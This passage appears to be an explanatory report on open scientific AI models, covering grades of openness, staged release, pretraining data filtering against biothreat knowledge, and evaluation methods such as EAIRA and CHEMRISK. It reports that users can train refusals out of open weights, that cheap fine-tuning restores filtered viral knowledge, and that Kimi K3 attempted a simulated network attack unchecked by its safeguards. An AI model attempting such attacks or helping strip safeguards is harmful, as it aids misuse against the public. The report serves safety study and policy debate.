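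At the TPC25 session on federated training, an Nvidia speaker was due to present NVFlare and an Argonne researcher was due to present APPFL, a rival package. The Chandler team evaluated both packages, and Carlson credits direct work with Nvidia, Argonne and a third developer, Flower, for the memory savings. Two of the three belong to the consortium, but nothing indicates that the consortium brought them together with the weapons laboratories. The team is now adapting the workflow to train models of the equations used in physics simulations, as part of the Genesis Mission.

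## Open scientific models and the arguments about their safety

The weapons laboratories built Chandler on publicly available weights and plan to train it on documents that very few people are allowed to read. Many models described as open are also only partly open. The consortium wants open models for science, but their benefits and risks depend on what the developers release.

### Grades of openness

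An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and training records, so another group can see how the developers made it and, with enough computing power, reproduce it. In an open process, the developers also work in public during training, so outsiders see the failed runs and changes of plan. Three projects from 2026 differ in these respects.

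Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to Moonshot's information page, *Kimi K3*. The page does not describe the training data. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the company also published a technical report and three of its training tools. That headline calls the model open-source, but Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot calls it "open weight". The licence requires companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

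Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, develops its models openly. According to Open Athena, the non-profit that employs its engineers, the project publishes weights, intermediate copies of each model, the recipe for the data and all the code. Anyone could follow its 535-billion-parameter run live. Before pretraining was due to end on 1 December 2026, the team also published a prediction of the model's score on a standard test, based on runs 300 times smaller. A public forecast prevents developers from choosing a flattering measure after seeing the results.

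In July 2026, the US company Arcee AI and DOE announced Genesis-Science-1, a forthcoming open-weight model, as part of the Genesis Mission. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a model of the "trillion-parameter class", due for release later that year.

| | Kimi K3 | Marin's 535-billion run | Genesis-Science-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public since July 2026 | Part of Marin's usual release | Promised for late 2026 |
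| Training data | Not described on the model page | Recipe public | Not on the list of planned releases |
| Other material | Technical report, three training tools | Code, intermediate copies, live logs | Technical report, demonstrations, sample work environments |
| Training in public | No | Yes | No public training logs announced |

Only Marin comes close to being fully open. Even a data recipe is useful only to people who can obtain the same sources. Genesis-Science-1 may never be fully open, because contributors keep ownership of their data and set the terms for its use.

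### The case for openness

The consortium argues that science needs models that researchers can inspect and reproduce, that companies keep their data, methods and often their weights secret, and that public laboratories have the data and computers to build models openly.

The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives practical reasons why scientists need to inspect models and reproduce results. A laboratory may have to keep one version of a model for years, adapt it to a narrow field and run it on its own systems. If a company changes or withdraws a model that it offers only as a service, nobody can repeat an experiment that used it. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026), about another company's agreement to supply models to the national laboratories, quotes the stronger claim that nobody can do scientific discovery on a closed model.

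That claim is too strong. In 2024, Argonne surveyed its researchers after a session with a closed OpenAI model, and 82 per cent rated such models very important or critical to their team's success. A scientist can check a proof, a program or a measurement without knowing how the model arrived at it. Openness matters more when the model's answer is itself the evidence, as with a forecast that would take decades to test.

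The premise about company secrecy was stronger in 2023, when all the most capable models were private. BigDATAwire still described data, techniques and weights as trade secrets in 2025. Moonshot's own comparison puts Kimi K3 close to the leading closed models of July 2026 on some scientific tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.5 per cent, against 92.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, it trailed both, scoring 23.4 against 28.6 for Claude Fable 5 and 32.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

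Strong open-weight models therefore resolve the complaint about weights, but not the one about data. Without access to the training data, a scientist cannot tell whether a model derived an answer or reproduced one it was trained on, or find out which data accounted for the model's performance. The consortium could contribute more by publishing data, training records and tests than by releasing another set of weights. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Arcee argues that institutions doing sensitive work should also ask who trained a model and which country's laws apply to that company.

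The premise about public laboratories is half right, since they have unusual data. DOE is contributing that data to Genesis-Science-1, along with research problems and expert judgement, but Arcee has secured the computing power and will do the training. Marin's large run depends on computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia head Jensen Huang and his wife.

### The case for restriction

The opposing argument also has three premises: a model's scientific training may give real help to someone who wants to make a weapon, nobody can recall its weights after release, and users can remove its safeguards.

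According to Righetti, Lukosiute and Black in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, biosecurity specialists have traditionally divided the first danger in two. Language models "raise the floor" by making specialist knowledge accessible to novices, while specialised biological models "raise the ceiling" of what experts can do. A consortium model trained on both papers and genomic data could do some of both. In 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or obtain such weapons. The statement was precautionary and did not report that the model had helped anyone.

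The usual reply is that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. If a model only repeats what a search would find, its release changes little. This is a good defence of a general model that is weaker than Kimi K3. It is less convincing for a model trained on a national laboratory's unpublished results, because the data that make it valuable to scientists are missing from existing sources. The baseline also rises with each release, so a series of models may add a great deal of risk even if each adds only a little to the one before.

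Staged release partly addresses the problem of recall. A developer first offers the model as a service, which it can monitor and switch off, and publishes the weights only after testing. Moonshot followed a short version of this process with Kimi K3, launching the model on 16 July 2026 and publishing the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

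In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The assessment covered only cyberattacks, but the greater worry about a scientific model is biology and chemistry.

Staged release also gives developers only limited time to prepare if others do not wait. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed OpenAI model from December 2025. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) reports the UK institute's conclusion that cyber defenders have a short time to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

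The premise about safeguards has the strongest evidence. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, and a company that runs the model can add filters around it. Someone who runs the weights on their own machine can leave out the filters and train the refusals away. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models it tested, even before anyone tampered with it. (The test measured willingness and detail, not whether the answers were correct.)

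### Leaving dangerous data out of training

A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. This has to happen before training, so in the consortium it would be the job of the people who assemble the data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained several from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without documents related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents, and in one version they then ran some of these through a small classifier to avoid removing harmless biology. The strictest version removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. They measured the effect with questions that are harmless in themselves but indicate relevant knowledge, after discarding those that other models could answer from the choices alone.

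On the harder form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge did not suffer. They also resisted fine-tuning (further training on a smaller data set) meant to restore the missing knowledge, even after 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. But when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well, so a model connected to a search tool could regain much of what its developers had left out. No defence the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

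Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, which is closer to the consortium's plans for genomics. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, leaving different groups of viral proteins out of the training data. In one test, they compared the models' rankings of mutations by predicted effect with laboratory measurements, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement. In the largest model, leaving out all known viral proteins lowered the average correlation for viruses by 0.124 and hardly changed it for other proteins.

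Excluding viral proteins from the data had a larger effect on larger models. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 with the full data but by only 0.071 with the viral proteins excluded. Most of the loss was in one family of viruses, so the exclusion protected unevenly across viral families.

Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing sequences restored its performance for at most $80 of computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in the 2025 study would also cost less than $100, so the "resistance" in that study was strong only compared with other methods. The cost rose with model size, but neither study tested a model close to a trillion parameters.

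Both estimates assume that the attacker has the missing data, and viral protein sequences are largely public. Excluding results that a laboratory has never published should remain effective for longer, because outsiders have no copy to add back. Laboratories such as Livermore therefore have a stronger reason to screen their own unpublished data than to remove public papers from a shared collection.

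Excluding such data also hinders legitimate science, since a model that knows little about viruses is less useful for vaccine research. One proposed solution is to confine the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the network during training, so that the developer can remove that part from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users. Some developers have accepted the loss instead. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of the genomic model's training data.

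### Trustworthiness and misuse

When the consortium's founders promised "trustworthy" models, they were mostly addressing whether scientists can rely on a model's answers, rather than what a malicious user could do with them. A trustworthy model in this sense is accurate and unbiased, its confidence matches its record, and it gives the same answer when the same question is repeated. Making a model more reliable can increase the risk of misuse, because a model that never makes a mistake in chemistry is more useful to everyone, including someone who wants to make a weapon.

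*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) lists safety as one of six parts of trustworthiness, alongside truthfulness, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. A model could therefore score well overall and still have a serious misuse problem.

The most detailed evaluation work linked to the consortium is EAIRA, a method for testing language models as research assistants. Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues developed it at Argonne as part of AuroraGPT (*EAIRA*, 2025). Franck Cappello, who also helps lead the consortium's evaluation group, presented it at TPC25. According to AIwire's *From Trust to Scale in LLMs*, he asked there how researchers could come to trust a model as they trust a telescope or microscope, whose workings they understand.

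### EAIRA's four kinds of test

The quickest tests are multiple-choice questions, which measure the breadth of a model's knowledge. For astronomy, the team had a language model write 4,425 questions from 885 review articles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, with 85 per cent. For a broader test called AI4S, 140 researchers helped to write and review questions in five fields, and the team had accepted 254 when it published. Each question has five choices, so guessing would score 20 per cent. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 26 per cent, compared with 49 per cent on GPQA, an established test with four choices.

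Cappello and colleagues conclude that AI4S is the harder test. Some of the difficulty may come from flawed questions, because reviewers who judged the same question agreed on whether to accept it only 61 per cent of the time.

In open-response tests, the model writes an answer or a program. SciCode has 80 research problems, divided into 338 steps, and the best models solved only 7.7 per cent of the full problems. In another test, seven experts graded GPT-4o's answers about atomic layer deposition, a method of growing very thin films. The answers averaged 3.7 out of 5, but the experts found at least five cases of invented information.

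In lab-style experiments, a specialist takes several models through a real research problem and compares each answer with what a human colleague might offer. One problem, which a team had solved in a paper a few months earlier, was how to save copies of a large model during training without slowing the work. GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach the paper's central idea, and the newer o1-preview needed one. Perplexity Pro got top marks on several steps, partly because it could search the web and found the paper. The method shows a model's abilities in detail but takes two researchers five or six hours for a specific task.

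Field-style experiments study many ordinary conversations between scientists and a model. Argonne collected 180 in one day in November 2024, all with o1-preview, the closed model in the survey mentioned above. About half the researchers compared the model to a doctoral student or postdoc, but only 21 per cent thought its solutions notably original. The team then used another language model to look for weaknesses in 125 of the conversations. It flagged poor critical judgement and uncertain experimental design, but nobody had yet checked its results against human assessments.

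The scores are now mainly of historical interest, since by July 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 was answering 91 per cent of GPQA Diamond correctly. The methods have lasted better, especially a consistency test in which the team wrote the same molecule in different but equivalent notations. GPT-4's predictions generally became less accurate when the notation changed, which a single score on a standard test would not reveal.

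### Chemical risk and Livermore's research

Almost all of this measures skill and trustworthiness. The exception is CHEMRISK, a test of whether a model's knowledge of chemistry could be dangerous, which the Argonne team developed with specialists from Livermore. It uses general properties of molecules as stand-ins for knowledge about explosives. The first trial covered two OpenAI models:

| Model | Understanding chemical notation | Molecular design | Synthesis |
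|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| o1 | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Every score is a multiple of 20 per cent, which is consistent with only five questions per category, so the trial shows little except that the test works. The test also measures what a model can do, not whether the model would refuse a dangerous request or how much it would help a real attacker.

Livermore researchers Evan Antoniuk and Bhavya Kailkhura co-authored the EAIRA paper. This is the closest documented link between Livermore's research and the consortium's evaluation work. However, the paper came about through AuroraGPT, and the two laboratories paid for it from their internal research funds.

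Kailkhura also works on trustworthiness outside that project. Lawrence Livermore reported that its staff had co-written two papers on the subject for a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. One of them, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), examined how compressing a model to make it cheaper to run affects its trustworthiness. It covered three models, five compression methods and eight aspects of trustworthiness. Storing each parameter in fewer bits, down to 4, largely preserved trustworthiness, but removing half the parameters damaged it.

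This matters for open weights because people who download a model often compress it. Even in its 4-bit format, Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes. A laboratory that tests the original and then runs a compressed version may be relying on results that no longer apply. *UNICOMP*, a later paper by von Rad, Cao and Geiger, extends the comparison to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, and includes safety tests.

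### Who decides on a release

The consortium has no known published rule on when a member should withhold a hazardous model. BigDATAwire says the consortium offers a forum for ethical questions, and lists fairness, privacy, intellectual property and legal compliance, but not weapons. A rule would be hard to enforce because the members own the models. The laboratory and DOE would decide whether to withhold a Livermore model.

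DOE says Genesis-Science-1 will use approved tools in isolated environments, keep a record of its actions and need human approval for decisions about safety or publication. These controls are part of the system that the laboratories will run around the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. DOE acknowledges that models with open weights still need controls and leaves each institution to enforce its own. Its call for contributors (Department of Energy, 2026) commits the programme to "responsible AI" but sets no misuse test that the model must pass before release.
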